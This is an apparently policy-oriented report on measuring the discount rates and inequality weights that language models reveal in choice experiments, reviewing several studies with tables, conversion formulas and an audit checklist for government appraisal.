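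Forcing a choice can also make a weak preference look firm. When Mahajan and colleagues let models answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends", every model gave one of those answers in at least 48% of the abstract comparisons. Leaving out those answers raised the correlation for Llama 3.1 405B from about 0.2 to about 0.7. But when the dilemmas also allowed those answers, many models' correlations fell to around zero or below, because the models made so few firm choices. An auditor can include "too close to call" as an answer and report how often the model uses it.

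Some models favour an option because of its position. Several small models that Reusens and colleagues tried kept choosing the first room whatever it offered. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, found large position effects in several of the 20 models they tested, and Buchanan and Foster found that moving an investment within a menu could change how much a model valued it. A model that always picks the first option will appear extremely impatient if "money now" always comes first. If the auditor swaps the order in half of the trials, the model will split its answers evenly at every amount, which shows that it is responding to position.

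Repeating a prompt shows how much of the answer is due to chance. Choukhmane and colleagues ran each person's prompt through their whole procedure five times. For the typical person, the recommended share of savings in stocks had a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points across those runs. This fell to 1.6 points when they kept the advice fixed and repeated only the step that turned it into numbers, so most of the variation came from the advice itself. If a model is equally likely to choose either of two options, the estimated share of answers favoring one option has a standard error of about 16 percentage points after ten repeats and 5 after a hundred.

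Longer descriptions can make a benefit seem more valuable. Llama 3.3 70B valued club access at HK$1,874 when the prompt mentioned breakfast and evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant, and at HK$864 when it didn't. Some of this difference is reasonable, since a guest who doesn't know about the breakfast would also pay less. But a department could similarly make its favoured option seem more valuable by giving it three paragraphs and the alternative one sentence. An auditor can check for this by describing the options at equal length and then rewording them.

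The test result applies only to the model version tested. Providers may offer a model under a plain name, such as "Claude Sonnet 5", and later change which version that name refers to, so it is safer to test a dated version where one exists.

### A preference score and two checks on it

Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026), in *EconEvals*, developed "litmus tests" of how a model chooses between conflicting goals. Each test produces three scores. The litmus score measures the model's preference, the reliability score measures how consistently its repeated choices fit a single preference, and the competency score measures whether it can do the same task when told exactly what to maximise.

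In one test of patience, a model chooses for a user between $100 now and a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years, and explains its choice. The test has 240 different offers, and each model answers every one 20 times, with the order of the options swapped in half of the repeats.

A perfectly consistent chooser with an interest rate of 5% would need about $105.13 to wait a year, so they would always turn down $105 and always accept $106. Fish and colleagues work out this pattern for every rate from 0% to 20% in steps of 0.1. The litmus score is the rate whose pattern is closest to the model's actual choices. The reliability score is 1 minus the distance between that pattern and the model's choices, so a perfect fit scores 1.

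The reliability score is needed because the procedure produces an interest rate for any set of answers, even random ones. If a model answered every offer at random, its answers would be equally far from every pattern, and its litmus score would be meaningless. Its reliability score would still be about 0.5, so a score of 0.8 is less impressive than it sounds. Of the 16 models in the study, 15 had reliability scores of at least 0.80 for patience, and Gemini 1.5 Pro had 0.75.

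To measure competency, the researchers tell the model which interest rate the user wants and count how often it chooses correctly. At 5% over one year, for example, it would face offers of $104, $105, $106 and $107. A model that fails this test may look patient or impatient only because it can't calculate compound interest. The 15 models tested scored between 0.94 and 1.

A model can be very competent and still have no stable preference. In another test, models assigned workers to tasks over 30 rounds. They were told to raise the company's revenue and keep pay equal, but not how to balance the two. Claude 4.1 Opus had a competency score of 0.97, so it could pursue either goal well when that was its only goal, but its reliability was only 0.65. On a scale from 0 (equality) to 1 (revenue), every run ended below 0.4 or above 0.8. An average would hide this split, and a department using such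 a model could get opposite advice on two similar projects.

Fish and colleagues also tested whether the user's name affected a model's patience, using 36 names on six models. The names made no significant difference, while the choice of model explained 97.9% of the variation. This is reassuring, but adding a name is a much smaller change than rewriting the description of an option. The researchers regard litmus scores mainly as a way to rank models, and leave open whether an implied interest rate carries over to other settings. A department shouldn't assume that a model would apply the rate implied by its choices about $100 to a £100 million flood wall.

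### Six models vote on cleaner rivers

Economists have long had to judge survey answers that they can't check. Clean rivers have no market price, for example, so researchers ask people how they would vote on a policy at a given cost, but the respondents never actually have to pay. Economists have developed concepts for assessing the validity of such surveys, and *Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) applies them to language models.

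Alexander and Kling started from a published survey that asked households in the basins of the Upper Mississippi, Ohio and Tennessee rivers to vote on clean-up policies. Each policy would cost the household a yearly tax for five years. The survey rated water from Level 1, its natural state, to Level 6, extreme degradation. They gave the survey text to six models and told each one that it was advising a family of four. The model could reason freely but had to finish with a yes or no vote.

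The nine scenarios combined three improvements with three areas. One improvement raised all water by one level, another brought all poor water up to at least Level 3, and the last brought it up to at least Level 2. The areas were the family's own watershed, a distant one of the same size, and the whole region, which is about 25 times larger and includes the family's home. Each of the six models voted ten times on every scenario at each combination of ten tax amounts, from $20 to $3,000, and three household incomes, $35,000, $75,000 and $200,000. This produced 16,200 votes, all but two of them usable.

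Content validity means that the questions describe the good, the payment and the decision clearly, and that the model is answering them instead of recalling the published results. Alexander and Kling kept the original wording but left out the water scale's published name to make recall less likely, though they acknowledge that it is still possible.

Theoretical validity means that answers move in the direction economic theory predicts. The most basic prediction is that support falls as the tax rises. In the first round, which covered the two watersheds at an income of $75,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes all 600 times, even when the tax was $3,000 a year, or $15,000 over the five years. At that tax, GPT-4o mini voted yes 87% of the time, GPT-5.6 Terra voted yes 8% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 never voted yes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o responded to the size of the tax for the distant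 watershed but hardly at all for the family's own.

The researchers didn't swap the order of "Yes" and "No", so a bias towards one answer could explain the flat results. Either way, nobody could use Haiku's votes to put a value on clean water, because no tax in the survey was high enough to change its answer.

To get a value from the votes, Alexander and Kling took the first tax at which fewer than half were in favour. As a second measure they fitted a smooth curve:

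share voting yes = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(α − βt))

Here t is the yearly tax, α sets the level of support and β measures how quickly support falls as the tax rises. Half the votes are in favour when α = βt, so willingness to pay is α ÷ β. If β is close to zero, as it was for Haiku, this ratio is not a usable estimate.

Theory also predicts that more of a good should be worth at least as much as less of it. Reaching Level 2 includes everything that reaching Level 3 does, and the models broke this rule only once, by an amount that could be due to chance. They also valued the distant watershed less than their client's own in all 33 comparisons that the researchers could score. The whole region should be worth at least as much as the home watershed inside it, but Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o failed this test in five of eight comparisons. When advising a family with an income of $35,000, Sonnet 4.5 valued the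 Level 3 policy at $1,620 a year for the home watershed and $919 for the whole region.

A survey respondent might give an answer like that because human attention is limited. Alexander and Kling argue that the same answer from an adviser is simply a mistake, because the adviser would be telling a client to pay less for strictly more. The adviser role therefore has the advantage that an auditor can call some answers wrong without knowing what clean water is worth.

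Sonnet 5 and Terra passed every test of theory that the researchers could score. In 69 comparisons across the six models, willingness to pay never fell as income rose. These results are weakened by the highest tax being only $3,000, because many comparisons passed by default when a value was above that amount.

The two calculations gave broadly similar results, but this is only weak evidence of convergent validity (agreement between different measures of the same thing) because both used the same votes. Changing the question made a much bigger difference. In an earlier round, the researchers asked the four older models for the highest tax worth paying at an income of $100,000. Haiku's typical answers ranged from $575 to $1,650 a year, which is hard to reconcile with its votes for $3,000 at a lower income. Letting the models reason before naming a figure multiplied Haiku's answers by 2.8 and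 GPT-4o's by 2.3.

The newest models' values also differed from people's. At an income of $75,000, Sonnet 5's values averaged about four times the human means from the original survey, and Terra's about six times. Both models' values also rose too fast with income. Between $35,000 and $75,000, willingness to pay was roughly 10% to 22% higher when income was 10% higher, whereas surveys of people usually find an increase well below 10%.

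An answer is reliable if it stays much the same when the question is repeated. Ten votes at each tax gave a rough idea of how much each model's answers varied. Stability over time was harder to check. Sonnet 5 and Terra were available only under undated names, and the two main rounds took place about a week apart, so some comparisons between areas and incomes may involve two versions of a model. The researchers could compare areas on the same day at the $35,000 income, and both models passed in that comparison too.

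The remaining concepts assume that the respondent has something at stake. Criterion validity compares what people say they would pay with what they actually pay. Models don't pay, so the closest equivalent is to check whether a model acts on what it says. Wang and colleagues took a step toward this by making models carry out whichever task they chose, such as sorting a short list or a long one. An auditor could ask a model for its discount rate, have it draft a full appraisal in a separate session, and check whether the appraisal uses the same rate.

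Incentive compatibility means that the format rewards honest answers. A question may instead lead a model to give the answer the user wants to hear. Consequentiality means that respondents believe their answers matter, and a model might likewise behave differently when the context suggests that its advice will have real effects. Alexander and Kling tested neither, although both seem important for a department that makes clear which option its minister prefers.

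### Coherent answers can be wrong

Suppose a policy would bring a family's local watershed up to at least Level 2 at a cost of $1,000 per household each year. Sonnet 5's value for an income of $75,000 is $1,808, so the policy passes. It fails if we use the survey's average of $492. The policy would pass under the values from both models whose answers were consistent with theory, even though it costs about twice what people said it was worth to them.

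The human figures can't be assumed correct either. On average, people valued the Level 2 policy slightly less for the whole region ($463) than for their home watershed alone ($492), even though the region includes the watershed. The gap could be chance. A model could therefore match people closely and do no better than they do on a test of coherence, or pass the test and be far from what people want. Alexander and Kling add that a model could pass by using a simple rule, such as a fixed share of income reduced for distance, without considering the policy.

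Discount rates are easier to judge in one respect, because governments set them. A model that applied 7% in every British appraisal would have near-perfect reliability and could score as well for competency, but its rate would be four percentage points above the official one. Consistency is a good thing to test first, because consistent errors are easier to find and correct.

An auditor can put these lessons into practice with eight steps:

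1. Record the model's exact version, the date, its settings and the full prompt.
2. Give the model the same role, and the same chance to reason, that it will have in real use.
3. Describe the options at equal length, swap their order in half of the trials, and allow "too close to call".
4. Ask each question at least 20 times and report the spread of answers as well as the average.
5. State a value, such as a 3% discount rate, and check that the model applies it correctly. If it can't, don't interpret its default as a preference.
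6. Change something that should matter, such as the cost, the delay or the size of the benefit, and check that the answers move the right way. Then change something that shouldn't, such as the user's name.
7. Measure the same value by a second route and investigate any large gap.
8. Compare the result with the official value for the right country and date or, if there isn't one, with evidence from people.

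## Discount rates that models reveal

Researchers have measured how dozens of models trade money now against money later. The implied discount rates for recent models range from about 4% to more than 50% a year, and much of that range comes from differences in how the researchers asked the question. Nearly all the questions are about private sums, so the results need converting before comparison with the 3% rate that Britain now applies to public projects.

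### What models want in return for waiting

The most detailed results come from the patience test by Fish and colleagues, in which a model chooses between $100 now and a larger sum later. The first four columns of numbers show the yearly interest rate that best fits each model's choices at each delay.

| Model | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years | 5 years, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
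| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.2% | 11.1% | 9.9% | 12.6% | 11.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.1% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 8.4% | 5.9% | 5.8% | 8.5% | 6.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 6.6% | 5.9% | 4.4% | 6.9% | 5.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 6.6% | 6.9% | 5.7% | 9.0% | 7.3% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.8% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 5.8% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 12.4% | 4.8% | 7.3% | 5.6% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.8% | 3.8% | 5.2% | 4.9% | 3.0% |
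| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.8% | 5.2% | 5.3% | 5.5% | 3.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% | 7.3% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8% | 4.3% | 3.3% | 4.8% | 2.9% |
| o4-mini | 3.1% | 4.1% | 3.7% | 4.7% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 4.4% | 4.1% | 3.4% | 3.9% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% | 3.0% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 8.4% | 5.7% | 6.4% | 5.6% | 3.7% |

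The last column converts the five-year rates to annual compounding, which governments use, to compare them with official rates. Fish and colleagues compound interest continuously, so at a rate r, $100 now is worth the same as 100 × e^(rT) dollars in T years. Claude 4.5 Opus's continuous rate of 5.8% is equivalent to an annual rate of e^0.058 − 1, or 5.97%.

Inflation makes a bigger difference. The prompt doesn't mention it and offers ordinary dollars, which will buy less in five years, whereas official rates are net of inflation. If prices rise by 2% a year, Claude 4.5 Opus's rate becomes:

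real rate = (1 + 0.0597) ÷ (1 + 0.02) − 1 = 3.9%

At Claude 4.5 Opus's discount rate, a pound that arrives in 30 years is worth 18p today before adjusting for inflation and 32p after adjusting for 2% inflation. The same pound is worth 36p at Britain's old rate of 3.5% and 41p at the current 3%. If inflation were 3%, the model's real rate would be 2.9%, just below the current British rate. Whether the model's rate is higher than Britain's official one therefore depends on the inflation forecast, which the prompt did not specify.

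Removing inflation also changes which £100 million option the models' rates favour. Discount rates above about 4.1% favour the roads, and lower rates favour the flood wall. With inflation included, the five-year rates of 15 of the 16 models would favour the roads. With it removed, six favour the roads, nine favour the flood wall, and GPT-4o's rate is about at the threshold.

Large differences between models remain. The adjusted rate is 3.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 7.3% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a difference that would be enough to switch a recommendation from the flood wall to the roads. The rates for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Opus differ by nearly as much, although their version dates are only about a month apart. If these rates carried over to appraisals, a department could change its discount rate just by updating its model.

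The user's name affects the discount rate much less. The only significant difference Fish and colleagues found between groups of names was in Gemini 3 Pro Preview, whose rate averaged 13.0% for names associated with women and 12.3% for names associated with men.

The yearly rate also varied with the length of the wait. All six Claude models gave a higher rate over five years than over one, whereas Britain applies lower rates to the distant future. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's rate fell from 24.8% at one month to 9.0% at five years. The one-month rate is high, but it amounts to only about $2.09 for a month's wait, compared with $0.75 at the five-year rate. One of the model's explanations mentioned the "mental load of a future receivable". A fixed charge of about $1.30 for the inconvenience would account for the difference and would hardly affect the rate over five years.

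Longer waits are therefore a better guide to policy, but the test stops at five years, and the flood wall protects people for 30. Some models' answers are also less consistent at five years. Claude 4.5 Haiku's reliability score at that delay was 0.68, so its 6.9% is a rough figure.

### Private money and public money

Even after these adjustments, the rates may not measure how much a model values the future. If a user can earn 5% a year in a savings account, a good adviser would tell them to take the $100 now unless waiting would earn them more than that, however patient either of them is. At five years, nine of the 16 models have unadjusted rates between 4.7% and 6.0%, about what someone might expect from a safe or fairly safe investment. These models may simply be comparing the offer with a typical return.

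Governments discount for different reasons than individuals do. Most of the British rate comes from rising incomes and systematic risk, which have little to do with whether one person should wait five years for $130. Claude 4.5 Opus's rate of 3.9% is close to the British one, but this could easily be a coincidence of market interest rates and inflation.

An auditor could check what the test measures by varying the savings rate stated in the prompt. If the model's switching point moved one for one with that rate, the test would be measuring the model's view of the market.

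The newest models in the study are Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, both from November 2025. There seem to be no published scores on this test for later models, but a different experiment includes some of them. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave 30 models a choice between an investment paying $20,000 in six months and one paying $100,000, $300,000 or $500,000 in ten years.

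Waiting for the $100,000 is equivalent to earning 18.5% a year, so a model with a discount rate below 10% should always wait. With no deadline in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 waited 81% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 62.5%. Both always waited for the larger sums. The offers are too generous to be used to estimate a discount rate near 3%.

Some of the averages in this experiment don't measure a preference, because the model's choice depended heavily on the order of the options. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the ten-year sum 94% of the time when that sum came second in the prompt and 17% when it came first, so its 55% average isn't evidence of a mild preference for waiting. Claude Opus 4.7 chose the ten-year sum 92% to 96% of the time regardless of order, so it did prefer waiting in this setting.

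The researchers also tried deadlines of one to five years, which only the six-month investment could meet. Claude Opus 4.7 always picked it, and GPT-5.4 nearly always did. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model from Alibaba, picked the ten-year investment about half the time, mostly depending on which option was listed first. Rios-Sialer and colleagues attribute the Claude models' success to a simple cutoff at ten years instead of reasoning. But the later investment pays out at ten years, so correct reasoning would produce the same cutoff.

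### A questionnaire designed for people

Psychologists often measure impatience with the Kirby questionnaire, which asks people to make 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one later. A typical choice is $80 today or $85 in 157 days, according to *Does cross-modal discounting generalize to non-WEIRD cultures?* (2025), a study that used the questionnaire in the United States and Japan. The answers are scored with this formula:

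V = A ÷ (1 + kD)

Here V is what a later sum A is worth today, D is the delay in days, and k measures impatience. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave the questionnaire to several models and compared the results with those published for people.

| Who answered | k | Extra needed to wait one year |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and Gemini (commercial versions) | 0.0016 | 58% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 58% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 91% |
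| People in the control group | 0.013 | 475% |
| Heroin patients | 0.025 | 913% |

The last column is k × 365. The researchers describe the models as extremely patient, which is true relative to the human controls, whose k is eight times as high. But with a k of 0.0016, a model would choose $100 today over any amount below $158 in a year. Adjusting for 2% inflation only lowers the rate from 58% to 55%, still far above any official discount rate.

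No single yearly rate corresponds to k, because the formula's implied rate falls as the wait gets longer. To convert k at any delay:

yearly rate = (1 + kD)^(365 ÷ D) − 1

A k of 0.0016 is equivalent to a yearly discount rate of 58% over one year, 31% over five and 10% over thirty, so anyone who reports k as a yearly rate should say what delay they used. The thirty-year figure is an extrapolation, since the questionnaire's delays are all shorter than a year.

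The human figures are also a poor benchmark for public policy, and a model that matched them perfectly would be useless for appraising a flood wall. Someone who discounted all money at 475% a year would gladly borrow on a credit card at 30% for anything they wanted. People filling in the questionnaire may be reacting to the trouble of collecting a few dollars later, or to doubt that the money will come.

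The questionnaire and the $100 test also give different results for models. A chooser with a k of 0.0016 would value the $85 in 157 days at about $68 and take the $80 now. At Claude 4.5 Opus's rate of 5.8%, the $85 would be worth about $83, so waiting would be the right choice. The studies may have used different versions of Claude, but the tests also differ in their sums, delays and wording. In addition, the questionnaire's 27 fixed choices can distinguish only a limited number of scores, which may be why three different models have exactly the same k.

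Rios-Sialer and colleagues therefore tried a more thorough method on the two Qwen models. They varied the later sum in each question, up to 20 times the immediate one, to find where the model switched between the two. With this method, the median k for Qwen3-4B was 0.018, or 657% over one year, instead of 91%. When they let the model reason first, they found a switching point in only 10 of the 27 questions. In one case it chose $31 today over $620 in a week. In others it argued for taking the money today but then answered "later".

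Larger models can be inconsistent too. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) used later rewards of about $25, $55 and $85 and told each model to weigh "the payoff of waiting against the time you must wait". In most models, including several that reason before answering, willingness to wait did not vary with the delay and reward size as normal discounting predicts. The high reliability scores on the $100 test may therefore not hold for other sets of offers.

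### How a model represents time preference

Two studies looked at what happens inside Qwen models as they make these choices. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can read and alter an open model's activations while it is running.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues used several methods to find which parts of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 affect its choice between sooner and later rewards. The methods agreed on layers 17 to 35, in the middle and upper part of the model. The activations there order periods of time from seconds to centuries. They separate a preference for waiting from a preference for taking the money early only over the few tokens after the user's message ends, before the model has written any of its answer.

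These layers also carry information unrelated to time, such as how reliable a chain of reasoning has been so far. The researchers did not find a part of the model devoted to time preference or a stored discount rate.

The researchers could still change the preference by steering the model, which means adding a chosen set of numbers to its activations. This multiplied the model's odds of preferring a long-term answer to a short-term one by about 3.4. Stronger steering made the model's writing worse.

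Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, measured the effect of steering in monetary terms. They averaged Qwen3-32B's activations for long-term answers, such as where an organisation wants to be in ten years, and subtracted the average for short-term answers. They then added or subtracted this difference while the model advised a user on offers of money now or later, with delays from one hour to ten years.

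Without steering, the model recommended the later sum 55% of the time. This rose to 80% with strong steering towards the long term and fell to 36% with strong steering towards the short term. At a delay of ten years, the model steered towards the short term always recommended the immediate money, even when the later sum was 100 times as large, which implies a discount rate of more than 58% a year. When steered towards the long term, it switched to the later sum before that sum reached 1.8 times the immediate one, which implies a rate below about 6%. Steering in a random direction had smaller and less regular effects.

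Steering can lead the same model, with the same knowledge and prompt, to give advice that fits a discount rate of either 6% or 58%. The strongest steering was a deliberately large disturbance, though, and may have changed more than the model's patience. Mráz and Shenk note that long-term answers in their training data also tended to be more abstract and preventive. Moderate steering towards the long term improved the model's score on a travel-planning test, but the strongest steering lowered it. Both teams also had the models answer without reasoning first. Steering requires access to the model's activations, so a department that uses a commercial model through its provider cannot use this method.

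### Roles, languages and earlier models

Prompt instructions are a simpler way to change a model's patience, but they don't always change it in the intended direction. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models choices about sums of around 20 cents. They told the models to be future-oriented or present-oriented, or gave them a role, such as finance minister or someone living through a national disaster.

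DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3 mini, two models that reason before answering, responded as expected. They became more patient when told to be future-oriented and less patient in a disaster, and they favoured later rewards when cast as finance minister. GPT-4o tended to discount the future more when told to be future-oriented. No model's answers changed systematically when the researchers told it that it was a person in Iran, the United States or Europe.

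The finance minister result is suggestive, because a department will probably give its model an official role. But the test cannot show whether any model would use an official discount rate. The most patient answer it could record was a discount factor of 0.95. If this applies to a four-week wait, as the sample choice between 19 cents now and 20 cents in four weeks suggests, it corresponds to a discount rate of about 95% a year, so a model that discounted at 3% a year would get the same score as one that discounted at 50%.

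In the earliest study, *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, Goli and Singh (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 22 languages to choose between 1,000 tokens in a month and a larger number later. GPT-3.5 chose to wait 37% of the time in Malay and 7% in Russian, but it chose to wait about as often when the interest rate was 5% as when it was 200%. Because its choices varied with the length of the delay but not with the size of the reward, Goli and Singh could not fit a discount rate to them.

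GPT-4 responded to the interest rate, but when it answered directly, its implied discount rates were above 100% a year in every language (119% in English with US dollars). Letting it explain its reasoning first made it more patient. It was also slightly more patient in languages such as German and Mandarin, which can describe the future without a special tense. Some studies have found the same pattern among people who speak these languages.

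Other early evidence suggested that models were patient. *Right vs. Right* (2024) gave models written moral dilemmas instead of sums of money, and the models put long-term interests ahead of short-term ones in 84% of cases. Models of that generation could therefore look patient or impatient depending on whether the question was about principles or money. Later models' discount rates of around 5% on the $100 test suggest a large change since 2023, but the tests differ too much to measure it.

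### Appraisal over generations

No published study seems to have asked language models what discount rate a government should use, or had them appraise a project that affects several generations and choose the weights themselves. This is the most important gap in the evidence for anyone appraising public spending, because all the rates above come from choices made for one person or household, or about investments with a single payout.

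The closest study is by Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*. They had four models estimate how American policies would affect the welfare of 100 invented voters. In one version, a model scored the effects of voting yes and of voting no from 0 to 100 for each of six five-year periods, covering 30 years in all. The researchers then added up the scores with this formula:

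total = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + … + α⁵u₅

Each u is the score for one period, and α sets how much each period counts relative to the one before. The researchers chose α and tried values from 0 to 1, so the results don't show the models' own discount rates. Because the scores measure welfare instead of money, a British user converting the 3% rate into α would first have to remove the part that reflects rising incomes. Britain's pure time preference of 0.5% would give an α of about 0.975.

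In the study, telling a model to give more weight to the long term moved the votes on policies that divide experts towards the model's default, the answer it gave when the prompt described no voter. GPT-4o agreed with its default 63% of the time when it predicted how voters would vote, and 83% when it judged their long-term interests. Average support for increasing immigration rose from 59% to 92%.

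A low discount rate gives more influence to whoever forecasts a policy's distant effects. If a model supplies those forecasts, its opinions about the policy can influence the appraisal through them, even when the discount rate is the official one. A minister who asks for a lower rate to give future generations more weight might also give more weight to the model's political leanings.

Researchers who ask models what discount rate to use can compare the answers with those of economists. In 2001 the economist Martin Weitzman surveyed economists about the rate for long-term public projects. *Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting* (2024) reports that their average answer was 3.96%, with a standard deviation of 2.94 percentage points. An answer of 7% from a model would be about one standard deviation above that average and more than double the rate Britain uses now.

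## Weights that models give to richer and poorer people

No published study seems to have estimated a model's inequality aversion (ε) by having it choose between helping poorer and richer households with stated incomes, though this would be easy to do with a few such choices. Researchers have instead asked models to divide work, goods and aid. The same model can look strongly egalitarian in one of these tests and tolerant of large gaps in another.

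### Working out ε from choices

In the official formula, the weight on a pound is proportional to income raised to the power −ε. Suppose a model must choose between £1 for a household on £20,000 and £x for a household of the same size on £40,000. If it has no preference between them, then:

20,000^−ε = x × 40,000^−ε

This gives x = 2^ε, or ε = ln x ÷ ln 2. If x is 1, ε is 0 and every pound counts the same. If x is 2, ε is 1, and if x is 2.46, ε is 1.3, the UK's value. The reference income cancels out, so an auditor doesn't have to choose between median and mean income.

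The auditor would raise x in steps until the model switched. A model that helps the poorer household when x is £2.40 and the richer one when x is £2.50 has an ε between 1.26 and 1.32. The auditor should repeat the test with a different income gap. If the richer household's income were £80,000, a model with an ε of 1.3 would switch at £6.06. A model that follows a rule of thumb, such as counting the poorer household double, would switch at £2 in both tests. Its ε would appear to be 1 in the first test and 0.5 in the second, so no single ε would describe it.

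The model should decide for other people and receive no share itself. Many experiments instead use the dictator game, in which a player divides money between themselves and somebody else. *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?* (2025), a study of MBA students, points out that 78% of the Yale law students in an earlier dictator experiment gave priority to their own income, so the intended measure of their preference for efficiency over equality partly measured selfishness.

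Some published figures resemble ε but measure something different. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) reports two "inequity aversion" parameters for Google's Gemma, 0.454 and 0.542. They come from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other can reject it. The first measures how strongly the model avoids getting less than the other player, and the second how strongly it avoids getting more. Neither would make sense in the Treasury's formula, where the person doing the weighting compares two households of strangers.

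### Four workers and thirty rounds

The most systematic evidence on equality comes from the task allocation test by Fish and colleagues. A model manages four workers for 30 rounds and gives each of them one task per round. Pay depends only on the size of the task. Revenue is the size multiplied by the worker's productivity, and the best worker is 19 times as productive as the worst. To maximise revenue, a manager would always give the biggest task to the most productive worker, who would earn roughly eight times as much as the least productive. Equalising pay costs the company about 30% of its maximum revenue.

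To score a run, the researchers plot its revenue against the gap between the best-paid and worst-paid workers. They draw a line from the most equal result possible to the most profitable one, find the point on the line closest to the run, and score the run by how far along the line that point lies. The reliability score is 1 minus the standard deviation across runs, so a model that alternated between the two extremes would still score about 0.5.

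| Model | Score (0 = equality, 1 = revenue) | Competency | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | 0.07 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| o4-mini | 0.07 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.10 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.16 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
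| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.17 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 0.19 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.21 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.23 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5 | 0.23 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.89 |

Fifteen of the 16 models leaned towards equal pay, and several gave up nearly all the extra revenue to get it. The exception, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, had high competency and reliability, so its preference for revenue looks genuine. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score of 0.33 may only reflect poor management. Twelve models had reliability scores of at least 0.80. Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored lower because their runs tended towards one extreme or the other.

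None of these scores can be converted into an ε. The total size of the tasks is fixed, so the workers as a group earn the same whatever the model does, and equal pay costs only the company. If only the workers' pay counted, equal pay would be the better choice at an ε of 0.1 as well as at an ε of 10. Estimating ε would require knowing who receives the company's revenue and how rich they are, and the prompt doesn't include that information.

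A rough calculation shows how misleading a conversion could be. The workers' total pay is 7,200 units, and equalising it costs the company about 31,000 units of revenue. Suppose this pay is each worker's whole income and the revenue would otherwise go to people on average pay. With an ε of 1.3, equalising pay would be worth less than 3,000 units, so it would fail by a wide margin under the Treasury's weights. Most models still came close to equal pay, presumably because the prompt named small pay differences as one of two goals.

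Fish and colleagues also compared the scores with two measures of political bias. The first was ModelSlant, a 2025 project in which Americans rated the partisan slant of models' answers. Companies whose models favoured equality more in the task test also had models rated as more slanted towards the Democratic party, with Gemini models at one end and Grok and OpenAI's older models at the other. The second was an OpenAI study from October 2025, which found less liberal bias in the GPT-5 models than in their predecessors. The GPT-5 models also put less weight on equal pay, with scores of 0.21 and 0.23, compared with 0.00 to 0.07 for the three older models.

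This evidence is suggestive, but the first comparison covers only four companies and the second only two generations of models from one company. Neither shows that a model's politics affect its advice on spending. A department might still want to know about the link, because ministers of one party could reasonably object to a default that resembles the other party's platform.

### Models as mayors and planners

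A different allocation test suggests the opposite. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) told 20 models that they were the mayor of a small town and had to assign tasks "fairly and efficiently" to 12 members, which were smaller language models of varying ability. A member earned a commission for each task it was given, even if it failed. The study measured fairness as 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the number of tasks per member, so 1 means everyone got the same number. Efficiency was the number of correct answers relative to their computing cost.

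The fairness scores ranged from 0.415 for GPT-5 to 0.637 for Kimi K2. Assigning tasks at random scored 0.817, and always choosing whoever had received the fewest tasks scored 0.959. GPT-4.1, which kept pay almost perfectly equal in the first test, scored 0.483 in this one. Shi and colleagues conclude that most models prioritize the group's productivity even though this causes severe inequality.

Some of that inequality added very little productivity, however. A simple rule that favoured the members with the best record reached 122 on the efficiency measure, while no model got above 70. Grok 4 did worse than the fewest-tasks rule on both fairness and efficiency, so no way of weighing the two goals would justify its choices. It mostly followed members' initial test scores, which had a correlation of 0.88 with the number of tasks it gave them, compared with 0.26 for their actual returns. Its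 allocations reflect poor judgement of ability and are not evidence that it values efficiency.

The prompts probably explain part of the difference between the two tests. Fish and colleagues named equal pay as a goal and reported each worker's total pay after every round. Shi and colleagues asked for fairness without defining it, and their models saw only the last three turns. Other changes to the prompt also affected fairness. When DeepSeek-V3 had to explain each choice in one sentence, its fairness score fell from 0.59 to 0.45. Promising a reward for equal allocations, or threatening a penalty for unequal ones, raised fairness scores by an average of 0.08 across ten models.

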